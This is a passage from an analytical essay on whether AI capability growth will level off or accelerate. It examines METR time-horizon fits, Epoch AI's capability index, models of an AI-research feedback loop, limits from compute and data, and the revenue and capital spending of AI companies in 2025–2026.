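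*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) suggests that better statistics wouldn't have helped much. Moss estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks and the ability of the AI systems together, and tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. In one the horizon grows exponentially, in another its growth accelerates, a third allows either of these or a slowdown, and in the fourth the horizon levels off. All four fit the data about equally well, but the exponential version reaches a horizon of one month in late 2028, the accelerating version reaches it about ten months earlier, and the version that levels off almost never reaches it.

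Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The estimated date stayed close to the one he had initially assumed, so the data contained almost no information about it. When a METR researcher pointed out that earlier models might rule out some of the shapes, Moss added data going back to 2019 and again found little difference in fit. The third shape, which allowed for slowing, fit better when it sped up. The data therefore give little support to the idea that progress has already slowed, but they are compatible with a ceiling that hasn't yet begun to slow it.

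### Epoch AI's test on later data

Ge and colleagues, like Moss, mostly judged their curves by data they had already used. A stricter test is to fit a curve only to the earlier models and see how well it predicts the later ones. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, applies this test to eight curves and four measures of capability. Epoch fits each curve to the data up to some date, checks its predictions for the next six months, adds one more observation and repeats the process.

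The four measures are METR's horizon, on a logarithmic scale, and three indexes built by Epoch AI. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. The second index uses several mathematics tests, and the third uses WeirdML, a test in which the AI gets five attempts to write a working machine-learning program without outside tools.

Progress accelerated on all of these except WeirdML. The best predictions came from two straight lines, one for models with reasoning training and one for models without it. The reasoning models started higher, and their line was two to three times as steep. For METR's horizon, that means a change from one exponential to a faster one. Several super-exponential curves also predicted well, including one with a singularity, and Epoch AI says it can't determine the growth rate precisely.

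The result counts against Ge and colleagues' claim that growth was already slowing in mid-2025, but less against their prediction of a later plateau. Epoch AI let the slope of two of the eight curves change in either direction, so the test could have detected a slowdown that had already happened. But none of the curves had a ceiling, so it couldn't have compared a coming plateau with continued growth. Both teams attribute the recent gains to reasoning models, but they disagree about how long those models will keep producing gains.

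Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in skills other than mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in those two fields, which makes both skills easy to improve through trial and error in training, and companies have concentrated on them. The exception, WeirdML, has only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, which Epoch AI says is too little to rule out a change there.

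The ECI provides a little evidence from after July 2026, when METR's data end. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the leading score at 167 in September 2026, compared with 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. That is a rise of about 16 points a year, slightly above the 14 that Epoch AI estimates for the period since September 2024. The scores show no plateau yet, but this is a weak test because, in Ge and colleagues' second model, reasoning was only three months past its inflection point by September 2026 and still had much of its growth ahead.

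### Scott Alexander's argument from the age of the trend

In May 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gave the paper by Ge and colleagues first place in a mock hall of fame for wrongly identified S-curves. The solar forecasts came second. The United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates came third, because they repeatedly showed the decline levelling off from the year they were made. Alexander accepts that every exponential ends, but sees no reason to expect one to end at the time someone analyses it.

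Alexander prefers to understand the process behind a trend. For people who say they can't do that for AI, he proposes Lindy's law, which says that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. The rule assumes that an observer is equally likely to arrive at any moment in a trend's life, so the chance of arriving in its last two-ninths is two in nine. A seven-year-old trend that ends within two years would be in its last two-ninths. Counting from 2019, Alexander puts the chance that AI progress changes course within two years at 22%, and the chance that the current trend lasts at least another seven years at 50%.

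He concludes that anyone who is sure AI will stop short of some dangerous level must either model what will stop it or explain why they reject this default.

The best reply uses Alexander's own rule, which counts from the last time the trend changed shape. If Epoch AI is right, that was in autumn 2024, when reasoning models appeared and growth sped up. In that case, the present trend was only about 20 months old in May 2026, and the same arithmetic gives a 55% chance that it changes within two years (24 months out of 44). Alexander could answer that he means the longer rise since 2019, whatever its speed. But a forecast of when AI reaches a given level depends on the speed, so the shorter period is the relevant one.

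The rule also doesn't predict whether progress will speed up or slow down. The change in 2024 was an acceleration, and the next one could be too, so a 55% chance of another change is not a 55% chance of a plateau. The rule gives little support either for extending the present line or for expecting it to flatten.

A sceptic can also object that the hall of fame contains only plateau forecasts that failed, and that a collection of trends people extended too far would be just as easy to assemble. Solar installations support his case less well than when he wrote, because forecasters now expect them to fall in 2026. His criticism of Ge and colleagues is fair on the 2025 inflection point, but it does not refute their broader claim that a plateau is compatible with the data.

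Alexander's point about the burden of proof applies to both sides. Anyone who names a date for the plateau needs evidence about its cause, and so does anyone who is confident that nothing will intervene. His 22% is a reasonable starting figure only for someone who knows nothing about AI except its age, and forecasters also know a good deal about the money and computing power behind it.

### One course of progress on several scales

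Suppose an AI system takes the same test every year, and its odds of answering a question correctly triple each time.

| Year | Correct answers | Odds of success | Ability score (one point per tripling of the odds) | Questions per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.11 | −2 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.33 | −1 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 50% | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 75% | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 90% | 9 | 2 | 10 |
| 5 | 96% | 27 | 3 | 28 |

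The percentage of correct answers follows an S-curve, the odds grow exponentially, and the ability score rises in a straight line. In the last year, the system gains six percentage points, a quarter of its gain in the third year, but the average number of questions it answers between mistakes almost triples. The table alone can't show whether progress is slowing down.

*Large language models are not improving exponentially*, an essay from 2026, criticises charts that fit exponentials to percentage test scores. One chart showed results on GDPval, a test in which experts compare the work of AI systems with that of professionals. The fitted curve doubled every 237 days and stood at 87% on 5 March, so it would have passed 100% around 21 April. The essay is right that such a curve makes no sense. But it goes too far in treating the S-shape of test scores as evidence that AI itself is improving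 more slowly, because steady improvement produces the same shape on any test with a maximum score.

Ord gives the example of chess. A player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. A gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten. The ratings of chess programs have risen roughly in a straight line for decades, which some researchers call merely linear progress. One could equally say that the programs' odds of winning against a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

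The ECI resembles a chess rating. Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together, so that it can compare models that took different tests. A model's chance of success depends on the difference between its ability and the test's difficulty, and each extra point of ability multiplies its odds of success on a given test by the same factor. The zero point and the size of a point are arbitrary, so although Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150, GPT-5 isn't 15% more capable in any useful sense.

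METR's equation has the same form, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. If α rises by the same amount every year and β stays the same, the horizon 2^(α/β) grows exponentially. GPT-4 has an ECI score of about 126 and a horizon of about four minutes, while GPT-5 scores 150 and has a horizon of about three and a half hours. The difference is 24 ECI points and 5.7 doublings of the horizon, or roughly four points per doubling. The same progress therefore looks linear on a plot of ECI scores and exponential on a plot of task length in hours.

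Small gains in accuracy can also turn into large gains in task length. If a task consists of many steps and a single error ruins it, an agent with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps. That number rises to 138 at 99.5% accuracy and 277 at 99.75%, so the length doubles each time even though the second gain in accuracy is half the first. Ge and colleagues cite Sinha and colleagues, who make this point in their research. Shrinking gains on a benchmark therefore don't show that useful ability is about to level off.

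On some scales, even ordinary progress produces a singularity. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, where an infinite value means only perfect reliability. Suppose a machine fails ten times in every 100 hours and engineers remove one of those failures each month. The mean time between failures starts at 10 hours, rises to 20 after five months and 100 after nine, and becomes infinite after ten. This is growth with an exponent of exactly 2, like the 1960 formula for world population, yet the engineers made the same modest improvement every month. Similarly, an infinite time horizon would mean at least an even chance of success on tasks of any length, which might seem extraordinary but wouldn't require infinite intelligence.

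METR's scale is useful because hours of human work mean something outside the test. But equal multiples of task length aren't always equal steps for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian analysed METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that it barely rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart. On tasks not used for fitting, their curve predicted results better than a straight line did, and the improvement was mainly for models with horizons between two and 15 minutes.

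When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' underlying ability instead of the time horizon, the points almost coincided with METR's published trend. They suspect METR's method has in practice been measuring this ability, which would explain why the trend looks so regular. They don't dispute that the published horizons have grown exponentially.

Their finding matters most for the longer tasks that METR would need to measure current models. Nobody knows how quickly difficulty rises with length for tasks longer than about a day. If it hardly rises, steady gains in ability would look like an acceleration in time horizons. If it rises steeply, the same gains would produce a flattening curve, so an S-curve in future data could come from the tasks rather than from a slowdown in AI progress.

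A complete halt would be easier to recognise. If new models no longer did better than old ones at anything, every scale that ranks them correctly would show a flat line. A flat line on a single test is weaker evidence, because the models may already answer every question on it correctly.

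## AI that speeds up AI research: how strong the loop is

Fitted curves can't yet show whether AI progress will level off, so some researchers try to measure the feedback loop behind it by estimating how much a better AI system helps its developers build the next one. AI systems clearly help, and more than they did a year ago, but estimates differ on whether that help is nearly enough to make progress accelerate by itself or only a tenth of what that would take.

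### Good's argument and its missing premise

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

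That conclusion also requires that the machines get better faster than the remaining problems get harder. Suppose a machine improves its own design by 10% in a year. Its successor is 10% better at the work, but the easiest improvements have already been made. If the remaining ones are 20% harder to find, the successor improves the design by only about 9% the next year. Growth slows down even though every machine still designs a better one, as Good said.

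A post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) compares machine design to chess, where returns diminish. If the yearly gain in intelligence is proportional only to the logarithm of intelligence, growth is barely faster than linear. A machine whose intelligence rose from 10 to 1,000 would triple its yearly gain, but its percentage growth rate would fall by 97%. The post argues that diminishing returns of this kind are very plausible for machine design, though nobody can be sure of them. That possibility is enough to refute Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but it doesn't rule one out, so the question has to be settled by measurement.

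### What full automation would need

Jones's equation includes the premise that Good left out:

dA/dt = δL^λ × A^(1 − β)

The parameter β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ sets how much extra research labour helps. When AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research labour L rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency A. Growth in A then accelerates if the return to research, r = λ/β, is above 1.

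When r is only slightly above 1, growth accelerates slowly. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and the growth exponent p is 1.1, so A has to grow about a thousandfold before its growth rate doubles. If β were 0.3, r would be 2, and a tenfold rise in A would double the growth rate.

Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but their ratio, r = λ/β, can be calculated from two growth rates. The growth rate of A is δL^λ/A^β, so if it has been steady, L^λ and A^β must have grown at the same rate. Then λ times the growth rate of research effort, L, equals β times the growth rate of A, so r is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of L. The same calculation gave an r of about 5 for transistors.

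For AI, Cunningham and colleagues use the estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Research effort has grown about as fast. The staff of leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If both efficiency and effort triple every year, r is 1, the border between a loop that fades and one that accelerates.

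Cunningham and colleagues also cite two studies of software, by Erdil and colleagues (2024) and by Eth and Davidson (2025), in which the direct effect of known algorithms on the discovery of new ones is too weak to make growth accelerate. Any acceleration would have to come from AI systems doing more of the research.

### A threshold of 15% per point

AI systems don't yet do all the research, so we can't tell from r alone whether progress is accelerating by itself today. Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by two more elasticities: how much total research effort rises when AI systems become more capable, and how much more capable they become when algorithms become more efficient. If the product of all three is above 1, acceleration is self-sustaining. In the fully automated case above, research effort rises in proportion to efficiency, so the two extra elasticities multiply to 1 and the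 full product equals r.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Across past models, the score rises by about 4.5 points each time training compute doubles, or about 6.5 points each time it grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). They assume that better algorithms raise the score as much as the equivalent increase in compute. If r is 1, the loop then sustains acceleration when each extra ECI point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

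At the threshold, each one-point gain in an AI system's score leads to about one more point. A system that scores one point higher raises research effort by 15%. With an r of 1, that eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient, and multiplying 15% by 6.5 gives about one point.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how far the loop is below the threshold by comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 together with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, when studies didn't yet agree that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its engineers put their own speed-up from Claude at about fourfold. A fourfold rise over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. To reach 15% per point, the engineers would have had to become more than nine times as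 productive.

At 9%, the loop returns about 0.56 of each point, which is not enough to sustain acceleration. Algorithmic efficiency would still grow about 2.3 times as fast in the long run as it would from growth in people and computing power alone, by the 1/(1 − g) formula from the microphone example. If that outside growth stopped, progress would slow, as it would have in chips.

The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the effect of the latest models may be well above it. If Claude made engineers only 1.3 times as productive halfway through those 16 points, the rise from there to fourfold would average 15% per point, right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be growing, and point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

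### How much the threshold moves

The calibration depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve, and published estimates range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found progress of 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Their figures and the threefold figure from Ho and colleagues cover only pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. For the whole development process, Whitfill and colleagues (2025) estimate 3.5-fold a year and Ho (2026) estimates tenfold. The table keeps the other assumptions unchanged, including research effort that triples every year.

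| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research (r) | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With tenfold progress, the threshold falls to about 7%. The observed 9% is above that, so the same survey of engineers would imply that self-sustaining acceleration has already begun.

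There is a good argument for the higher estimates, since developers now get much of their progress from later stages of training, which a measure of pretraining misses. But combining a recent estimate of progress with an older estimate of research effort is risky. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI systems for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If that work already makes up a noticeable part of all research, effort has been growing much faster than threefold a year. Faster growth in effort lowers r and pushes the threshold back up.

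Cunningham and colleagues also suggest using company budgets to estimate the effect of capability on research effort. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, an input that gets 20% of it has an elasticity of 0.2, because otherwise the company could do better by moving money to or from that input. The effect of a more capable AI system is then γ × S, where S is the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems as researchers, and γ is how much one ECI point is worth compared with running more copies. Estimates from 2023 put γ between 0.15 and 0.3.

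Reaching the 15% threshold this way would require spending more than half of the research budget on running AI researchers even if γ is 0.3, and slightly more than the whole budget if γ is 0.15. The 9% from the survey would require 29% to 58% of the budget. AI companies don't publish this share, but OpenAI's hundredfold rise within six months means it was tiny until recently. So either the engineers overestimated their speed-up or γ has risen since 2023. Both are likely, since people are poor judges of their own productivity and γ comes from combining two studies of much older models.

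### What AI companies report about themselves

Most of the evidence on how much AI contributes to AI research comes from companies that sell AI. According to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, Anthropic says Claude wrote more than four-fifths of its code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code. Anthropic also reports that its engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

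Neither figure translates easily into research effort. If writing code takes 30% of an engineer's week, an AI that did all of it instantly would make the engineer only 1.4 times as productive, because the other 70% would take as long as before. Lines of code are an even weaker guide, since AI systems may write more lines than a person would for the same job.

Anthropic's test of research judgement is closer to measuring what the loop depends on. It compared the choices of Anthropic's AI systems with those of human researchers at points where a project could go in several directions. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. This is also Anthropic's test of its own product, and good choices speed up research only if someone can carry them out.

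Surveys outside the companies find smaller effects. In METR's survey of technical workers in early 2026, respondents put their productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times. These are also self-reports, which can be unreliable even when they come from people with nothing to sell. In METR's controlled experiment in early 2025, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so that result is no longer a good estimate of the effect, but it is still a reason to prefer experiments to surveys where possible.

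Anthropic also estimates that the share of its AI research led by Claude rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, based on ratings by its own models. Claude led this work under human supervision, and Anthropic's chart shows no research task that an AI completed fully autonomously.

### Why Naam finds a larger shortfall

In September 2026 the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam estimated that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' central figures of 9% and 15% imply that less than a doubling would be enough. Naam expects AI to keep improving extremely fast by the standards of other technologies, and he concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. But he doubts that the loop will run away without a major conceptual breakthrough.

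Naam's main evidence on the state of AI research comes from OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. OpenAI's models succeeded without human help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their 80% time horizon, the task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time, was about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and July was no better than the average. Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% time horizon of about three hours on METR's standardised tasks. Naam extrapolates from ECI scores to estimate a horizon of about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, which is 16 times the horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks.

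As Naam admits, the comparison is between different tasks. It also measures how long AI can work alone, not how much it speeds up the people it works with. A researcher who has to correct an assistant every 15 minutes may still get twice as much done. And if researchers give the models harder work as they improve, the success rate can stay flat while the models become much more useful. OpenAI's records are therefore strong evidence that full automation of research isn't imminent, but much weaker evidence about the size of the shortfall.

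The formula of Cunningham and colleagues gives a shortfall of Naam's size under less generous assumptions about the engineers. A fourfold speed-up in people's work raises research effort less than fourfold, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge this but don't adjust their 9% figure for it. According to Cottier and colleagues (2024), salaries account for about a third of the cost of developing a model. If people's work has an elasticity of one-third, a fourfold speed-up raises research effort by a factor of only 1.6, or 2.9% per ECI point. The loop would then have to be about five times stronger. If the true speed-up is twofold, the top of the range in METR's survey, the loop would have to be nearly eleven times stronger.

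Different ways of converting an engineer's faster work into research effort can therefore explain the whole gap between the two estimates. Naam's range is more realistic here, since experiments do use a large part of the budget. But his range also depends on the speed of algorithmic progress. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the loop falls short by a factor of only about 2.5 to 5 after the same deductions. On present evidence the loop is probably below the threshold, but the size of the shortfall is uncertain by a factor of several.

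### Experiments that need computing power

Researchers test ideas by training models, so more ideas are of limited use without the chips to test them. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute went to the final training of the models it released, and the rest went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model.

How much this holds back automated research depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Suppose labour makes up a third of research and experimental compute two-thirds, and AI provides ten times as much labour. Research effort would rise fourfold if labour could fully replace experiments, but not at all if every idea needed a fixed amount of compute. In the intermediate case that economists often assume, where each input has a constant elasticity, it would rise 2.2-fold.

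Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily researchers can replace compute from changes in the price of researchers relative to the price of compute. If the replacement is easy, companies should hire more researchers when compute becomes relatively expensive. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the models. If a method that works in a small model usually works in a large one, more efficient algorithms let researchers run ever more experiments on the same chips. But if researchers have to test methods at nearly full size, each experiment needs more compute as the leading models grow.

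AI companies could settle much of this by giving their teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing the results. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest two cheaper options. Companies could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

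METR tested how spending more on AI agents affects their progress on a single research task. The agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their results roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements, for about $2,500 in labour per 1% gain in speed. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly take the fruit they can reach and then find almost nothing more.

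This suggests that running more AI researchers adds little at present, although the agents' curve comes from a single run on a single task. A more capable model can also find improvements that a weaker one can't. If each new model levels off at a higher point, better models could keep the feedback loop strong even while the returns to running more copies of the same model collapse.

### Gains that depend on scale and data

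The calibration also assumes that an algorithmic improvement works equally well with any amount of training compute. But Gundlach and colleagues found that past improvements helped large training runs much more than small ones, so part of what looks like progress in algorithms would have helped little without more chips.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. Doubling compute to 20 would then quadruple capability to 400. In this case, an automated research programme with a fixed number of chips could discover much better algorithms and get no benefit from them until it had more compute.

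But researchers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because they expected ever larger runs. A company with rapidly growing computing power has little reason to look for methods that get more out of a fixed amount. If chips became scarce or compute stayed fixed, AI researchers might look for different improvements, as university laboratories already do. So the historical pattern may exaggerate how much a future loop would depend on growing compute, but nobody has yet tested how far researchers could redirect their work.

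Data may also limit the loop. Millidge (2025) argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Better filtering of pretraining text is probably a one-time gain. Later stages of training depend more on exercises that developers write for the model, and AI systems could help write them. Ho and colleagues, by contrast, found that most algorithmic progress has had the same effect as having more data. If so, a shortage of data need not stop the loop.

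Some research tasks involve neither algorithms nor computing. Hindustan Times gives the example of negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised. It also warns against naming tasks that AI can't do, because designing new algorithms seemed fairly safe from automation until Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve began to do it. AI models still perform unevenly on tests of research skills. Recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but usually fail at complicated debugging. This unevenness makes growth spurts more likely than steady acceleration.

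### Narrow gains that do not spread

Even a self-sustaining loop might improve only some abilities. The loop needs AI that is good at finding better algorithms, and programs can often check such work, for example by measuring how fast a model trains. That makes the skill easy to train, as in mathematics and programming. Naam expects superhuman ability in all fields where work can be checked this way and thinks AI already has it in games, but he sees no reason why it must extend to judgement in general.

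Cunningham and colleagues therefore divide capability into a narrow kind, which improves algorithms, and a broad kind, which produces economic value. Only the narrow kind is part of the loop. Whether broad capability also accelerates depends on how much of each algorithmic gain carries over to it, and whether that share is shrinking.

Suppose the loop has a total elasticity of 1.1, so algorithms improve at an accelerating rate. Suppose also that each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency reduces the effect of further gains on broad capability by 0.2%. The corresponding figure for broad capability is then 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9. Because this is below 1, growth in broad capability would slow even as algorithms kept improving faster.

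Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that for this reason automating AI research is not sufficient for superintelligence. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one once people target it. Automated researchers that optimise for benchmarks could produce systems that are excellent at benchmarks and not much better at anything else. Reed calls his claims bombastic, and the argument is stronger as a reason not to assume that narrow gains will spread than as a prediction that they won't.

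Gains could spread if a narrow system discovers something of general use. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of algorithms that learn from far fewer examples and keep learning while in use. An AI system could find such an algorithm while trying only to raise a test score, and the algorithm would help in fields where data are scarce and answers are hard to check. The researchers still think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term.

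The choice of measure therefore matters even more to a forecaster once AI does much of the research. Scores in programming and mathematics would show an acceleration first, but they would be the least informative about whether it will affect the rest of the economy.

### Fast progress without self-amplification

It is tempting to take rapid progress as a sign that the loop is strong. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows why the two can come apart. He borrows the idea of a reproduction number from epidemics, where an outbreak grows if each case causes more than one new case. His number for AI research is

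R = χa/σ

Here a is how much one unit of extra capability could raise research productivity, and χ is the fraction of that gain that gets through testing, review and training into the next system. The last term, σ, is how much harder further improvement becomes with each unit of progress. A small gain grows from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1.

Suppose a unit of capability could raise research productivity by 12%, but only half of that gain reaches the next system, and each unit makes further improvement 10% harder. R is then 6/10, or 0.6. If a company doubles its researchers and chips, it may progress twice as fast, but it also reaches the harder problems twice as fast, so R stays at 0.6. If the company improves its testing and review so that 90% of the gain reaches the next system, R rises to 1.08 and progress amplifies itself, even though the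 AI system is no more capable.

Burtsev's threshold is closely related to that of Cunningham and colleagues, and he notes that they derived theirs independently. In his version, self-amplification doesn't start at any particular level of intelligence. Benchmark scores can't show when it starts either, because gains just above R = 1 grow so slowly that the curve looks like ordinary progress, and a company with huge resources can produce a steep curve with R far below 1.

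Above the threshold, the length of a development cycle limits how fast an extra gain can grow. The gain can grow by at most a factor of R per cycle, however many researchers and chips a company adds. If R is 1.2 and a cycle takes six months, that is at most 44% a year. The cycle length is the generation time that Ord drew attention to, and shortening it would raise the limit.

Self-amplification can also end by itself. In Burtsev's reference case, σ is 2 at the start of a research approach, 4 when capability is halfway to the limit of that approach, and 10 when it is four-fifths of the way. If χa stays at 5, R is 2.5, 1.25 and 0.5 at those points. Self-amplification ends three-fifths of the way to the limit, when R drops below 1, though a new approach could start it again. Burtsev chose these values to illustrate the model, so they don't predict when this will happen.

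His most practical result is that AI companies together can sustain a loop that none of them could sustain alone. They hire one another's researchers, read one another's papers and use the same software, so a discovery at one soon helps the others. If two companies each have an R of 0.7 and each passes on gains worth 0.4 to the other, their combined R is 1.1. A survey of Anthropic's engineers could therefore correctly find that the loop inside Anthropic is too weak to sustain itself, even if the loop across the whole industry is already strong enough.

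## Money, computing power and deliberate restraint

AI research needs chips, and so far customers and investors have paid for more of them every year. The research feedback loop therefore sits inside an economic one, in which better AI attracts money that buys more chips. Investors, power companies and voters can all interrupt this economic loop.

### How revenue buys better models

A better model attracts customers, who pay for it to do more work. The company that built it spends part of that revenue on chips, training data and experiments for the next model. More chips also let the company serve more customers at once. According to *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, the evidence for this loop is stronger than the evidence for the research loop. The article puts annual growth at three- to fourfold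 for leading AI companies' computing power and four- to fivefold for their revenue.

If computing power grows 3.5-fold while revenue grows 4.5-fold, revenue appears to have an elasticity of 1.2 with respect to computing power (ln 4.5 ÷ ln 3.5). At that elasticity, growth would speed up from one round to the next if companies kept spending the same share of revenue on computing. But this calculation attributes all revenue growth to computing power, including growth that came from better algorithms and new products.

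Suppose the true elasticity is 0.6 and a dollar buys 35% more computing power each year. After a year in which revenue grew 4.5-fold, a company can buy about 6.1 times as much computing power (4.5 × 1.35), which raises revenue about threefold (6.1^0.6). Revenue grows 2.3-fold the following year, and growth eventually settles at 57% a year. It doesn't fall to zero, as it would at constant prices, because computing keeps getting cheaper.

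80,000 Hours also cites the high return to chip research as evidence for this loop. But AI companies mostly buy chips that already exist, and twice the money buys about twice as many.

### What AI companies earn and spend

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares on the Nasdaq stock exchange. US rules require an outside auditor to check the annual accounts in such a filing, but not the half-year accounts. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge* gives the main figures from the filing, and Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* gives the company's own figure for the third quarter.

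OpenAI is still private. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, put its annualised revenue for 2025 at over $20 billion. Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a growing company it is well above what the company earned over the year. The evidence for 2026 is weaker. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* repeats a figure of $50 billion that one unnamed source gave Reuters in October, with $70 billion projected for the end of the year. Axios had already reported nearly $70 billion in September, also from unnamed sources. The two reports may have counted revenue differently, or the Axios figure may have been the projection.

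| | 2025 | 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue | $4.6 billion | $16.3 billion in the first half | filing; audit required only for 2025 |
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter | – | $17.0 billion | company statement |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | over $20 billion | $50 billion or nearly $70 billion | company statement for 2025, unnamed sources for 2026 |
| Capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft | $410 billion | $720–740 billion | company accounts for 2025, company plans for 2026 |

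The last row shows the plans that Fitzgerald (2026) added up in *Follow the CAPEX* at the end of October. Capital spending is money for lasting equipment and buildings. These four companies own most of the data centres that AI laboratories rent.

Companies often measure computing capacity by the electrical power their data centres can draw. Friar put OpenAI's capacity at 0.6 gigawatts in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 0.95 gigawatts, half of Friar's 2025 figure for all of OpenAI.

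Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 47% higher than its second. Together with the half-year total, that implies revenue of about $4.7 billion, $11.5 billion and $17.0 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. Quarterly growth fell from 143% to 47%, and the gain in dollars shrank from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. On an S-curve, gains shrink after the inflection point. But one quarter is weak evidence that revenue has passed that point, and a shortage of chips can hold back sales as easily as a shortage of customers. Growth of 47% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year.

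The filing shows that revenue covered nearly all of Anthropic's operating costs in the half year. The operating loss was $0.7 billion, or 4% of revenue, compared with 184% a year earlier. Computing cost $8.9 billion. The net loss was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge that arose because the company's valuation had risen, so most of it is not a sign that the loop had failed.

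### Why spending can run ahead of revenue and reverse

Anthropic's customers were not yet paying enough to cover the computing power it had ordered. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, puts those commitments at $518 billion, most of which Anthropic can't cancel. That is more than seven years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Data centres take years to build, so a company has to commit money based on the customers it expects. If they don't come, investors have to cover the difference.

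In November 2026 Anthropic raised more than $107 billion from investors, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), although the Nasdaq index had fallen more than 11% since early October. About $26 billion came from a private sale to companies including Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, TSMC, Google and Microsoft, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Most of these companies supply the AI industry with chips or computing power. Part of their money can return to them as orders, which raises their sales and share prices and makes the next investment easier.

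Such a loop also works quickly in reverse. The Paypers reports that prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October, then at $1.4–1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and at $1.2–1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% on 5 November. The value briefly passed $2 trillion again on the first day of trading. A company that sells the same stake at a valuation of $1.2 trillion instead of $2 trillion raises 40% less money for chips, even if its sales haven't changed.

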